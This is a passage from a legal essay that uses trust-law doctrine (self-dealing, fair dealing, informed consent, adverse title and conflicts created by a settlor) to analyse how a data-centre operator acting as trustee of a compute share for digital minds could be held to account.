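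But versions A and B would produce the same log, because only the rent differs. Payment records would show a low rent, but neither they nor the meter would show that the Operator knew about the $70 million customer when it set the rent at $50 million. To find that out, a court would need the Operator's sales forecasts, its messages to the customer and testimony from the people who wrote them. Logs therefore weaken Lord Eldon's reason when a trustee quietly takes capacity, but much less when the trustee takes it openly at a price that looks fair, which is the case the self-dealing rule was made for.

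### Should the trustee be allowed to defend a good deal?

In the best-known criticism of the strict rule, *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005), the American trust scholar John Langbein argues that a trustee should have to act in the beneficiary's best interest, but not necessarily in the beneficiary's sole interest. A conflicted deal would still be presumed invalid, but the trustee could save it by proving that it was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest.

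Part of Langbein's argument is historical. The English and American courts that enforced trusts settled on the strict rule about two centuries ago. They were very bad at establishing facts then, so a rule that made facts irrelevant was attractive. Those courts now have effective fact-finding procedures. Trustees also keep better records and must disclose more of them, which in his view largely removes the old fear of concealment.

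Langbein also thinks the rule misunderstands conflicts, because some do no harm and some deals benefit both sides. A dentist who recommends a gold crown profits from fitting it, but forbidding dentists to treat the decay they find would not help patients. Company law once had the same ban and replaced it with regulation. Trust law has accumulated so many exceptions, especially for banks, that well-advised trustees can often avoid the ban. When a trustee asks for permission in advance, the court already considers whether the deal is in the beneficiary's best interest. Langbein sees no good reason why courts should not also consider this afterwards.

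His argument has some force for compute, which is lost if nobody uses it. For the 1,000 idle hours when only the Operator could have used the share's capacity, renting at the market rate in version A would earn the share about $23 million and leave the Operator about $7 million. If the ban deters the Operator from renting, both get nothing for those hours.

The Operator would probably win that case under Langbein's test if it could prove the facts. Version A is harder because the Operator would have to show both that the rent was at the market rate and that renting out the 5 MW was better for digital minds than running them on it. Version B would almost certainly fail.

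Melanie Leslie, another American law professor, replied to Langbein in *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (2005). She argued that beneficiaries are often badly placed to monitor a trustee, who holds most of the information about the deal. They also lack the protections that markets give shareholders, who can usually sell their shares. She argued that Langbein's defence would turn a simple case into an expensive argument about fairness, and many beneficiaries would give up. In her view, the strict rule does not block good deals, since a trustee can disclose them and get consent or court approval first.

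Leslie's argument seems stronger for digital minds than for most human beneficiaries. A digital mind that does not exist yet can't watch the Operator or move its share elsewhere, and the Operator would have nearly all the evidence about rents and demand. Her answer about advance approval is weaker here, because the 1,000 idle hours last about six weeks and a court might take longer to decide. It would be better to write the conditions for such rentals into the trust's terms at the start.

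*It Pays to Set the Menu* (Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu, 2016) offers some evidence of what trustees do when the law lets them favour themselves. It studies 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that American employers offer. Workers choose from a menu of investment funds, and the fund company that acts as the plan's trustee often has its own funds on the menu, which American law permits under certain conditions. The paper uses menus collected by hand from company filings for 1998 to 2009 to compare how the trustees' own funds and outside funds fared after good and bad years.

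A poorly performing fund was much less likely to be removed from the menu if it belonged to the trustee. Past performance also had less influence on whether the trustee's own funds were added. Workers did not correct for this by moving their money. The trustees' own poor performers that stayed on the menu went on to lag by roughly 4% a year, after adjustment for risk and investment style. These returns did not support the innocent explanation that the trustees knew their weak funds were about to recover.

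The study can't show why anyone kept a particular fund, and employers also help choose the menu. But it is evidence against relying on good records alone. The menus and returns were all on record, yet the favouritism became clear only when researchers compared many decisions, most of which would have been easy to defend individually. The Operator would also make many small decisions about which hours to rent and at what price. Langbein could fairly respond that the trustees in the study did not have to prove in court that each choice was in the workers' best interest.

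### American pension law puts the burden on the fiduciary

Much of this debate is about who bears the burden of proof. American pension law keeps a broad ban but allows many exceptions, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court decided which side must prove that an exception applies.

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) bars the people who run a pension plan from having the plan do business with a "party in interest". That term includes any company that already provides services to the plan, so read literally, the ban would stop a plan from paying its own record-keeper. Another section of the act lists more than 20 exemptions, including one for necessary services at a reasonable price.

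In *Cunningham v Cornell University*, employees complained that Cornell had paid two companies too much from plan assets for record-keeping and investment services. As the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Trusts 2d* recounts, the trial court dismissed the claim because the employees had not alleged self-dealing or other disloyalty. The appeal court upheld the dismissal because they had not alleged enough to show that the payments fell outside an exemption. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that employees need only allege the prohibited transaction and that the fiduciary must then plead and prove the exemption. The court based this on the wording of the act, but noted that ordinary trust law also makes a trustee justify hiring an agent.

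The danger is that employees can sue over normal contracts. Mann's *Justices clarify pleading rules for retirement-plan litigation* describes three tools that the court offered to trial judges. A judge can order the employees to answer the exemption defence with specific facts, dismiss a suit that identifies no injury, or penalise lawyers who sue when an exemption obviously applies. Bloomberg Government's *Cornell Workers Score SCOTUS Revival of Retirement Plan Suit* reported that Justice Alito agreed with the outcome but expected "untoward practical results" because suits over innocent conduct would now reach the costly stage of exchanging evidence.

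So far the effects are limited. The federal appeal court in New York relied on *Cunningham* to revive one claim against a grocery company's plan but rejected others, according to PLANADVISER's *2nd Circuit Reopens Prohibited Transaction Claim Against Northeast Grocery*. Mayer Brown (2026), the law firm that represented Cornell, describes a case over a health plan's pharmacy contract in which the judge ordered the employees to answer the defence. They did so in April 2026. The firm thinks it is too early to know how often judges will issue such orders. The Cornell case went back to the trial court in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Cornell Retirement Suit Sent to District Court After SCOTUS Trip* (2025) lists the issues that were undecided, including whether the employees could have a jury.

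Congress may reverse the rule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6084* (2026) would put the burden of pleading and proof on the plaintiff under two of the act's prohibitions, including the one in *Cunningham*. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Passes Bill to Raise Bar for Benefit Plan Suits* (2026) reported that a House committee approved the bill 19 to 13 on 17 March 2026. The bill then awaited a vote of the full House.

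If a court treated the share like a pension plan, someone suing on its behalf would have to show only that the Operator had used the capacity. The Operator would have to prove that the rent was reasonable, which makes sense because it has the evidence. The comparison is imperfect because *Cunningham* was about hiring outside companies. The Operator's lease is closer to a fiduciary dealing with plan assets for its own account, which a separate part of ERISA forbids, and the exemption for reasonably priced services might not cover the lease.

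### Delaware lets companies approve the conflict

Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, has moved much further from the ban. At common law, a company's contract with its own director could be voidable simply because the director had an interest in it. *Finding Safe Harbor* (Rohrbacher, Zeberkiewicz and Uebler, 2020) argues that the legislature passed section 144 of the state's company law only to end that automatic result. Courts and lawyers later gave the section a broader role.

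Amendments signed in March 2025 made it broader still. Under the current Delaware Code, a court can't undo a director's conflicted deal or award damages against the director because of the conflict if the deal meets one of three conditions. These conditions are known as safe harbours:

- directors with no stake in the deal approve it, knowing the material facts, in good faith and without gross negligence;
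- shareholders with no stake approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote;
- the deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

Similar conditions apply to deals with a controlling shareholder. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, these deals can now pass with the approval of either an independent committee or the other shareholders, whereas earlier case law required both. To take the company private by buying out the others, a controlling shareholder still needs both approvals, unless the deal is fair.

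A Clearway Energy shareholder challenged the amendments after the company made a $117 million asset purchase with its controlling shareholder. He argued that the legislature had unlawfully taken away the power of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears such cases, to give a remedy. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Rutledge v Clearway Energy Group* on 27 February 2026. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144's Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026), it reasoned that the Court of Chancery can still hear these claims, even though compliance with the statute may rule out a remedy. The Supreme Court also allowed the amendments to apply to most earlier deals.

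Delaware has so far taken the opposite approach to *Cunningham* on the burden of proof. In *Ayers v Foley* (June 2026), a shareholder challenged a grant of shares to a company's founder. *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that the judge faulted the complaint for not giving specific facts suggesting that the safe harbour's conditions were unmet. The decision may not settle the question for every case, because the shareholder had also abandoned the point in argument and suits brought on a company's behalf already face demanding pleading rules.

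The first deal to fail the new test, in *Dodiya v Franklin* (26 August 2026), closely resembles Lord Eldon's example. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* (2026) sets out the facts as the shareholder alleged them, which the court had to accept at that stage. The chief executive of Whole Earth Brands sent his family's investment firm a confidential analysis that valued the company at $9.73 a share when the market price was $3.84. His father's side bought nearly $10 million of stock and eventually took over the whole company at $4.875 a share. That price was 56% above the share price before the bid affected it, but only about half the analysis's valuation.

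The board found out about the leak and still let the chief executive see confidential papers about the sale. The judge held that this could amount to gross negligence, which would rule out protection through the directors' approval. The shareholders' vote gave no protection either, because the company had told them that the chief executive received no such information. The judge still dismissed most of the directors from the case under a charter clause that limited their liability (Debevoise, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144*, 2026).

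*Dodiya* partly supports both Lord Eldon and Danckwerts. An insider's knowledge can mean that a price that looks generous is actually poor, but in this case the company's own investigation uncovered the leak. The company investigated because other directors had asked the chief executive about his links to the buyer and had the power to act on what they learned.

The Operator's board would be a poor substitute, because its independent directors would owe their loyalty to the Operator, which is the tenant, whereas in Delaware the independent directors owe theirs to the company that needs protection. Digital minds that do not exist yet also could not vote on the lease as shareholders can. Unless somebody independent of the Operator had the power to refuse the lease, only the third condition would be left, and a court would have to decide whether the rent was fair, which is the inquiry the self-dealing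 rule exists to avoid.

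## When may a trustee deal with the beneficiary, and could a digital mind consent?

A trustee who cannot safely buy from the trust may still be able to buy from the beneficiary. Suppose that 100 digital minds now exist, the law lets them hold rights, and they divide the share's 20 MW equally, so each is entitled to 200 kilowatts (kW). The Operator offers each of them $500,000 to give up 50 kW for a year. If they all accept, the Operator gets 5 MW for $50 million, as in version A. The difference is that each mind can refuse the offer.

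### What the trustee must prove

These purchases fall under the fair-dealing rule. The High Court of Australia stated the rule in *Clay v Clay*, in a passage reprinted in Hearsay's *When a Fiduciary Duty will be owed by Company Directors to Shareholders*. The beneficiary can have the purchase set aside unless the trustee proves that he took no advantage of his position, that he made full disclosure, and that the deal was fair and honest. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the beneficiary can still have it set aside. If the trustee proves all three, neither the beneficiary nor anyone claiming through her can challenge the purchase.

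Full disclosure by the Operator would include the large customer whose business makes the 5 MW worth $70 million, or $700,000 for each mind's 50 kW. If the Operator did not disclose that customer, its offer of $500,000 would probably also fail as unfair, even at the market rate. Even with a good price and full disclosure, the Operator could still take advantage of its position, for example by hinting that in the next power shortage it would switch off the minds that had refused.

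In *Wright v Lemon* (2024), the Western Australian Court of Appeal considered the limits of the rule. Peter Wright made his three children his executors and left them equal parts of what remained of his estate after specific gifts. In 1987 one of them, Julian, agreed to sell his brother and sister his interest in the estate, along with shares he already owned in the family company. The trial judge found that the buyers had breached their duty over the estate by not paying a fair price and not telling Julian that the estate was entitled to royalties and to part of any award in a pending arbitration. But the judge found that as executors they owed him no disclosure about the shares, which had never belonged to the estate. The appeal court agreed and dismissed Julian's appeal.

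The court added that disclosure is a defence and not a duty. By analogy, this rule would not require an Operator that never tried to buy the minds' compute to tell them what it was worth. If one of the minds had bought another 50 kW elsewhere with its own earnings, the Operator could bargain for that capacity as a stranger would, at least if it had learned nothing about that capacity as trustee.

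Lawyers disagree about whether fairness is a separate requirement. Edelman reports Conaglen's argument that the fair-dealing rule is not independent of the ordinary rules on conflict and profit and, despite its name, does not concern whether the bargain was fair. The court in *Wright v Lemon* likewise treated both dealing rules as applications of the no-conflict principle, which a fiduciary can satisfy by getting fully informed consent.

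On this view, the rules differ mainly in who has already agreed to the deal. When a trustee buys from the trust, only he has agreed, so the deal is voidable unless he can show that the beneficiaries separately consented. A beneficiary who sells to the trustee has already agreed, so the court only has to ask how much she knew. A low price would then be evidence that she did not know enough.

This makes a difference when a fully informed beneficiary still wants to sell cheaply. If only her consent matters, the sale stands. The wording of *Clay v Clay* also requires the trustee to show that the deal was fair, and the trial judge in *Wright v Lemon* treated both the low price and the silence as breaches. The *Clay* wording seems safer for digital minds, because a trustee that can influence what a mind wants may find it easier to obtain informed consent than to prove that it paid a fair price.

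### *Caldicott v Richards* and the missing time limit

Consent can fail even when the trustees take advice on how to get it. Wills & Trusts Law Reports' *Caldicott & ors v Richards & anor* (2020) describes the leading recent English example. Yvonne Caldicott's will left half of a family company to her daughter, Pamela Pearson, and half to a trust for Mrs Pearson, her brother, his wife and his adult son. Mrs Pearson was one of the two trustees, both of whom were solicitors who specialised in private clients' affairs.

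In May 2013 the trustees sold Mrs Pearson 15% of the company so that the trust could lend her brother money when he came out of bankruptcy. Her holding rose to 65% and the trust's fell to 35%. The trustees recognised that the self-dealing rule might apply, took a barrister's advice and had a disclosure letter drafted. The other beneficiaries then consented.

The letter gave the family reason to expect that the trust could buy the shares back. The brother, his wife and his son said they had understood that the trust could do this at any time once he repaid the loan. The trustees said the option had lasted only two years and had expired. No formal document recorded its terms, although a letter of wishes (a note of guidance to trustees) referred to them.

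Mrs Justice Falk rejected the argument that the price had been too low, and nobody alleged bad faith. But she found it more likely than not that nobody had made the two-year limit clear to the family before they agreed. Their consent was therefore not fully informed, and she ordered the parties to undo the sale once the brother had repaid the loan. She declined to remove the trustees because the family had proved none of their other complaints.

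The trustees might have avoided the problem by giving Mrs Pearson the shares. Charles Russell Speechlys' *Caldicott v Richards and self dealing* points out that the trust's terms allowed this because she was also a beneficiary. Having that option was no defence, because the trustees had chosen to sell.

The Operator could make the same mistake with the terms for recalling compute. Suppose it accurately describes the price and future demand in its letter to the minds, and tells them that a mind may recall its 50 kW if its needs grow, but doesn't mention that a technical schedule limits this right to the first 90 days. If a court followed *Caldicott*, a mind that tried to recall its compute in the sixth month could have the sale set aside, even if $500,000 had been a fair price.

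### When disclosure makes advice worse

The Operator would probably also advise the minds on whether to sell, and admitting that it wanted the compute for itself might not make it more careful. The best-known evidence for this is *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005).

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment, which involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some estimated the value of coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Others, the advisers, examined the jars closely and suggested a value. The estimators always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers told only some estimators about this conflict. The jars held $18.16 on average.

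| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Excess over the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 | less than $1 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | more than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled advisers' exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply, and may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

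The people who received the advice also discounted it too little. Cain describes a separate test in which 112 students answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to raise their answer, or to lower it. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

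Later work supports the finding about advisers more than the claim that disclosure harms the people they advise. In 2019, Sah repeated a follow-up study that Cain's team had published in 2011. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists the repeat as successful. But Sah found little or no support for effects on the people advised, such as higher or less accurate estimates, and noted that the 2011 study had not found much either.

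Robertson's *Biased Advice* (2010) repeated and extended the original experiment and found that disclosure may help when the adviser knows only a little more than the listener, but can do harm when the adviser knows much more. Access to an unbiased adviser had the strongest effect on how well people did, though they were poor judges of when they needed one. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reported another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

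The Operator would know far more than the minds about demand for compute, and it would have no competition as their trustee. Admitting a conflict of interest is least likely to help under these conditions. The fair-dealing rule requires more than the experiments did, because the trustee must disclose the facts that affect the deal as well as its own interest, and can lose the purchase if it does not. Experiments on students guessing at coins are also weak evidence of how digital minds would treat biased advice. Still, Robertson's result is a good reason to give the minds an adviser whom the Operator neither chooses nor pays.

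### When a court consents for the beneficiary

A six-year-old cannot consent to her trustee buying her house, however well he explains the price. According to the legal reference service Lexis+, consent protects a trustee who buys trust property only if it is fully informed and comes from all the beneficiaries who have full legal capacity. In England, the Variation of Trusts Act 1958 lets a court agree to changes in a trust on behalf of children, adults who lack capacity and people not yet born. With a limited exception, the court must be satisfied that the change benefits them.

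When a court consents for a child, it decides whether the deal is good for her, which may not be what she wants. The court often relies heavily on an independent valuation. Grant (2022), in *The trustees’ self-dealing rule is less strict than you might think*, gives a court-approved valuation as one basis on which a court may allow a trustee's purchase.

A valuation works well for a house because the child can buy another one with the money, but it would work less well for compute. If a mind's speed is roughly proportional to its power, a mind that gives up 50 of its 200 kW for a year loses a quarter of that year's experience, or about three months of life at its usual speed. If it cannot buy other compute with the $500,000, no broker could determine whether the money was worth three months of the mind's life, and a court would have to decide.

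A court would find it harder still to judge a deal on behalf of digital minds that did not exist yet. It can assume that an unborn grandchild will need a home and an education, but it would not know how many minds there would be, how fast they would run or what they would value. It would probably have to compare the deal with leaving the compute in their share. This cautious standard would rule out some useful deals.

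### A trustee that shaped the mind

An adult digital mind, if it were legally competent, would not need a court to consent on its behalf. But its trustee might have helped determine what it wanted. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the related problem of whether people may design new minds to support a settlement that preserves certain rights and privileges for humans.

They think such a settlement could be defensible as a compromise that respects moral uncertainty and reduces conflict. Societies already protect groups whose support is expensive, such as elderly and disabled people, and the case for protecting humans would be stronger if the digital minds themselves endorsed it. But designers might engineer the minds' preferences to make them agree. Parents teach children to respect family and existing norms, but many people would object to instilling the same attitudes by editing the genes of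 eggs and sperm, partly because this bypasses the child's own mind and will.

Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons why digital minds may differ from human children. A human child has a natural starting point that parents can leave alone, but programmers have to give a digital mind some set of preferences, so they might as well choose ones with better consequences. A child engineered to have a particular wish might also suffer because it conflicted with deeper ones, while designers might be able to build a digital mind without that conflict. Shulman and Bostrom do not claim to have fully answered the objection.

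Neither reason helps much when the designer is also the buyer. Somebody has to choose a mind's preferences, but it need not be the company that wants the mind's compute. If the Operator trains the minds to be content with 150 kW and then offers to buy the other 50 kW, it can disclose everything, including the training, and the minds will still sell. The Operator could hardly prove that it had taken no advantage of its position.

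The price would also be hard to judge. Shulman and Bostrom describe a mind whose only preference is that somebody press a particular red button at least once. Once someone had pressed it, such a mind might sell all its compute for nothing without regret. If a fair price is whatever satisfies the seller, the Operator could make any price fair by training the mind to accept it. A court would do better to use the market price, and to ask who chose the training goals and whether they did so before the Operator wanted to buy.

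### Information and the power to switch off

Julian Wright could look at the family company's documents, meet its auditors and ask his father's old business partner about the mines. A digital mind that runs in the Operator's data centre might see only what the Operator lets through. To prove full disclosure, the Operator would need a record of what it had told each mind and what it had withheld. Full disclosure would be much easier to prove if the mind could search for rival offers and talk to its own adviser.

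The Operator could also influence a mind's answer by controlling when the mind runs. It might pause a mind after sending the offer and wake it an hour before the deadline. It might delete a mind that refused, or leave that possibility open. Shulman and Bostrom expect there to be economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds often and replace them with ones that earn more from the same hardware. A mind facing erasure might accept very poor terms in return for more running time, even if the Operator never threatened it.

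The trust's terms could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing that a mind would keep running at the same speed, and receive the same information, whether it accepted or refused. Without such a guarantee, its acceptance would be weak evidence of consent.

### Copies and later minds

Suppose a mind sells its 50 kW and is then copied. The copy remembers agreeing to the sale, but it may not have consented. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If it is a new person with its own claim on the share, it has not sold that claim. If it is the same person, the sale may bind it, but the trust's terms would have to specify how the two divide the money and the remaining power.

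The Operator could also rehearse the sale on copies of a mind. It might try its offer on a thousand temporary copies, find the wording that nearly all of them accept, delete the copies and send that wording to the original. Even if every statement in the offer were true, the Operator would again have taken advantage of its position, because no outside buyer could have practised on the seller this way.

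Each mind can sell its own 50 kW whatever the others do, but a lease of 5 MW from the undivided share would need the consent of every mind affected. If the trust's terms allowed a majority to decide instead, the Operator could copy the willing minds until they outnumbered the rest. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who creates duplicates of themselves might have to share their own vote with the duplicates. The same rule would remove the Operator's incentive to copy willing minds.

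A sale can harm minds that join later, even if every current beneficiary agrees to it. Suppose the original 100 minds sell their 50 kW each for ten years, and 300 more join in the second year. The 400 minds then divide the remaining 15 MW and get 37.5 kW each instead of 50 kW. The newcomers never agreed to the sale and received none of the money. A beneficiary can sell only her own interest, so by analogy the Operator would need a court's consent on behalf of the later minds. It could avoid needing that consent by buying for short periods, or by agreeing to return capacity as the population grew.

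Shulman and Bostrom want their settlement between humans and digital minds to last much longer than a ten-year sale. One approach they suggest is to create a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to preserve the settlement, including when they design later generations. They recognise that a compromise can look attractive in advance and still be wrong to enforce later. The earlier minds would also have their own conflict of interest, because they would choose the preferences of newcomers who might otherwise ask for a larger share.

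### A mind that understands the bargain better than its trustee

One could object that this protection suits a child but would be patronising for an advanced digital mind, and that the Operator is the one who needs more protection. Such a mind might read the contract in a second, model the market better than the Operator's staff and notice a missing time limit at once.

*Wright v Lemon* gives this reply some support. Julian Wright had a master's degree in business and his own solicitors. He had valued the family company at between $75 million and $120 million, a range the judge thought broadly correct. He argued that his brother and sister also owed him a duty of disclosure as directors of the company. According to Hearsay, the courts disagreed, partly because he could inform himself and did not rely on his siblings.

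But his abilities did not excuse his brother and sister from disclosing what they knew about the estate's royalties. Intelligence helps a beneficiary use facts, but it cannot replace facts that only the trustee has. A brilliant digital mind might suspect from the Operator's eagerness that a large customer was waiting, but it could not know that the customer would pay $70 million. However brilliant the mind was, the Operator could also have chosen its preferences.

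The reply is more convincing as a warning about the remedy. Because only the beneficiary can undo the bargain, a mind that forecast prices better than the Operator could sell its compute and, if prices later rose, search the Operator's disclosures for a gap that would let it undo the sale. The Operator might respond by refusing to buy, which would hurt minds that wanted to sell. The trust's terms could limit this risk by giving a mind only a short time to challenge a sale once it had received all the facts and independent advice.

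## What if the trustee already had its own claim to the same resource?

A digital mind can sell only compute it owns, and the Operator might dispute that ownership. Suppose the deed that created the trust gives digital minds "20 MW" without specifying where to measure it. For every 4 MW that reaches the servers, the site uses another 1 MW for cooling. If the 20 MW is measured at the servers, the trust owns 25 MW of the site's supply. If it is measured at the grid connection, the trust owns 20 MW of the supply, and 16 MW of that reaches the servers. The 5 MW difference in supply equals the amount the Operator leased in version A.

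If the Operator agrees that the 5 MW belongs to the share and wants to rent it, the self-dealing rule applies. If it says the 5 MW never belonged to the trust, it is claiming that it owes no rent and there is no lease to undo. A trustee that could decide for itself who owned the property could escape the conflict rules by claiming the property as its own.

### Disputing the beneficiary's title

Trust law forbids a trustee in office to claim for itself property that it holds for the beneficiary, which is called setting up an adverse title. The trustee gained control of the property by accepting the trust, so it may not use that control to defeat the trust. A similar rule stops a tenant who has moved into a house from denying that the landlord owns it.

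An honest trustee does not have to give up something that really is its own. It can ask a court to decide what the trust covers, with someone else arguing for the beneficiaries. It can also resign, hand the property to a successor and then sue for it as a stranger would. Waiting would not help the Operator, because in England the Limitation Act 1980 sets no deadline for a beneficiary to recover trust property that the trustee still has.

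Until the court ruled, the Operator could rent the disputed 5 MW to an outside company and hold the $50 million annual rent in a separate account for whichever side won. That would be better than leaving the servers idle.

If the Operator once owned all 100 MW and wrote the deed itself, the dispute would be over its own wording. Courts have traditionally read an unclear grant against the person who made it, which would favour the share, though modern judges tend to do this only as a last resort. If a legislature had written the wording instead, the court would ask what the statute meant.

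### Rights older than the trust

A trustee may also agree that the property belongs to the trust but have an older right over it. Section 802 of the Uniform Trust Code makes an exception for earlier contracts and claims, but only those the trustee acquired before it contemplated becoming trustee. This stops a company from granting itself a cheap lease a month before it takes the role. The code's official comment warns that an old contract still deserves scrutiny, because the trustee's interest may affect how it carries the contract out, and suggests asking the court to appoint a special fiduciary to complete it.

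The leading recent English case is *Newman v Clarke* (2016). According to WTLR's *Newman v Clarke* (2017), William Clarke put £150,000 into a trust in December 1996 and took a lease of a property in April 1997. A statute gave tenants like him the right to buy the freehold, or permanent ownership. The trust's original trustees bought that freehold on 19 June, and Clarke became a trustee six days later. In 2015 he gave notice that he would use his right to buy. The beneficiaries argued that the purchase would be self-dealing.

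The judge ruled for Clarke without a trial. He held that the self-dealing rule covers transactions that need both sides' agreement and does not stop a trustee from using a right that he held before he took office and can exercise alone. He relied partly on a Victorian case, *Vyse v Foster*, for the point that a settlor cannot cancel someone's existing rights by making him a trustee. Holbech (2019), in *Court Authorisation of Self-Dealing by Trustees*, describes *Newman* as a leading case, though he was the barrister who won it.

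The decision does less damage to the self-dealing rule than it might seem, because a tribunal could fix the price and terms if the parties disagreed, so Clarke did not have to bargain with himself. The timing is more troubling, because Clarke took the lease only 75 days before he became trustee of a trust he had funded. An American court would probably have asked whether he was already considering becoming trustee when he took the lease.

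The right must also be the trustee's own. In *Wright v Morgan* (1926), a trustee took over his brother's right under their father's will to buy land from the estate, and then bought the land. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, set the purchase aside. By analogy, the Operator could not buy another company's old option over the share and then use it.

The Operator would have few rights older than the trust, even though it once owned all 100 MW. A company cannot contract with itself, so it had no lease or option over its own power before the trust began, and could keep only what the deed left out. A subsidiary might have a better claim. Suppose it had signed a five-year lease of 5 MW two years before anyone proposed the trust. The remaining three years would probably stand. If the lease let the subsidiary extend for two years at a rent set by an independent valuer, *Newman*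 suggests it could. If the lease left the new rent "to be agreed", the Operator would be on both sides of the negotiation. If the lease gave no right to extend, a new lease would raise the same objection as the trustee's renewal in *Keech*.

### When the trustee says the trust owes it money

The Operator might claim money from the trust instead of power. Suppose it spent $8 million on transformers before the trust began and says it was promised repayment. The law has long dealt with this problem among executors, who pay a dead person's debts and are sometimes creditors themselves.

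English law once let an executor keep what the dead person owed him before paying other creditors of the same rank, because he could not sue himself. If an estate worth £10,000 owed £10,000 to the executor and £10,000 to a builder, the executor could take everything, although an equal division would have given each £5,000. The Administration of Estates Act 1971 abolished this right. An executor may still pay himself in good faith when he has no reason to think the estate is insolvent, but the act does not give the same protection to someone the court put in charge of the estate solely because he was a creditor.

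Under section 9252 of California's Probate Code, a judge, rather than the executor, allows or rejects the executor's own claim against the estate. If the judge rejects it, the executor can sue the estate, and the judge then appoints a lawyer to defend the estate at its expense.

American bankruptcy law goes further and keeps claimants out of the office. When officials appoint a trustee to sell a bankrupt's property and pay the creditors, they must choose a "disinterested person". The Bankruptcy Code's definition excludes creditors, shareholders and insiders, anyone who was a director, officer or employee of the debtor in the two years before the bankruptcy, and anyone with an interest materially adverse to the estate. (When a company tries to reorganise rather than close, its own managers usually stay in charge, partly because they know the business.)

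The stricter treatment makes sense because a bankrupt's property usually cannot pay everyone. An executor who pays himself a genuine debt from an estate with plenty of money does not deprive the other creditors, but in a bankruptcy every dollar paid to one creditor is lost to the rest. The share is more like a bankrupt's property when demand for compute exceeds supply. Under the bankruptcy standard, the Operator could not be trustee. California's approach would let it stay and send its $8 million claim to a judge, which seems enough for a single old debt but not for daily competition over energy.

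### When the settlor created the conflict

Family trusts often have trustees with conflicts of interest because the settlor wanted those people in the role. The leading case is *Sargeant v National Westminster Bank* (1990), which the Court of Appeal of New Zealand recounts in detail in *McLaughlin v McLaughlin* (2023). Henry Sargeant, a retired farmer, let three farms to his three children, who worked them in partnership. His will made his widow and the children trustees of the farms and expressly allowed the trustees to buy trust property. After the widow and one of the sons, Charles, died, the other two children took over Charles's share of the tenancies, as the partnership agreement allowed. Charles's estate kept his interest in the farms themselves.

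The surviving children wanted to sell the farms, possibly to themselves, with the tenancies still in place. The farms would have been worth much more without tenants, so Charles's estate argued that the trustees had to end their tenancies first. The English Court of Appeal accepted that the trustees' interests as tenants might conflict with their duty, but found a "conclusive objection" to applying the rule. Their father, not the trustees themselves, had put them in that position through the tenancies and the will, and Charles had been a party to the partnership agreement. The trustees still had to get the best price they could for the farms with the tenancies in place.

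The New Zealand court applied the same reasoning to neighbouring land. John McLaughlin had owned five hectares next to his parents' land for about 25 years when they put theirs into a trust in 2004 and made him one of the trustees. His parents had always planned for both properties to be developed together, and chose him partly because he had "skin in the game". His brothers later demanded the profits he had made. The court let him keep the profits from his own land because his parents had created that conflict of interest when they set up the trust.

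The court treated John's work as project manager differently. His company charged the trust $120,000 a year, and the judges thought his father would have approved if he had been alive. But John's parents had not discussed a paid job for him when they set up the trust, so the judges held that he needed express permission to be paid. They turned to a clause that let trustees in a profession or business charge for their work, and dismissed the brothers' appeal.

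If a legislature takes 20 MW from every large data centre for digital minds and names the operator as trustee, the operator can argue, like the Sargeant children, that someone else put it in a position of conflict. It could keep serving customers with its own 80 MW, even if that competition made the share less valuable. It could also keep a prior right to the site's cooling on hot days. Like the Sargeants, it would still have to get the best terms available for the share. To rent 5 MW of the share to itself, it would need express permission in the statute, similar to the permission to buy that Henry Sargeant's will gave his trustees.

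In *Breakspear v Ackland* (2008), Mr Justice Briggs said that courts should normally read such exceptions to the self-dealing rule narrowly, though clear evidence of what the trust was for can justify a broader reading. The man who set up the trust had always meant his partner, Patricia, to benefit from it and eventually become a trustee. At a single meeting in 1995, she signed a deed that made her a trustee, and then, as trustee, signed two more that made her a beneficiary and gave her an income after his death. The deeds would have been unobjectionable if signed in the opposite order. The judge did not accept the man's plan as a sufficient answer by itself, and considered whether a clause in the trust allowed her to benefit.

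The statute might therefore have to spell out what the Operator may do. Such overlaps will be hard to avoid, as they are in trusts of Māori land. Mondaq's *The rule against self dealing for trustees*, which discusses the geothermal dispute *Fenwick v Naera*, reports that trustees of Māori land commonly have links to neighbouring trusts.

### What impartiality requires

The statute might instead put all 100 MW into one trust for both the Operator's customers and digital minds, and might even make the Operator a beneficiary. Pension funds work somewhat like this, since some of their trustees are workers who will draw pensions from the fund.

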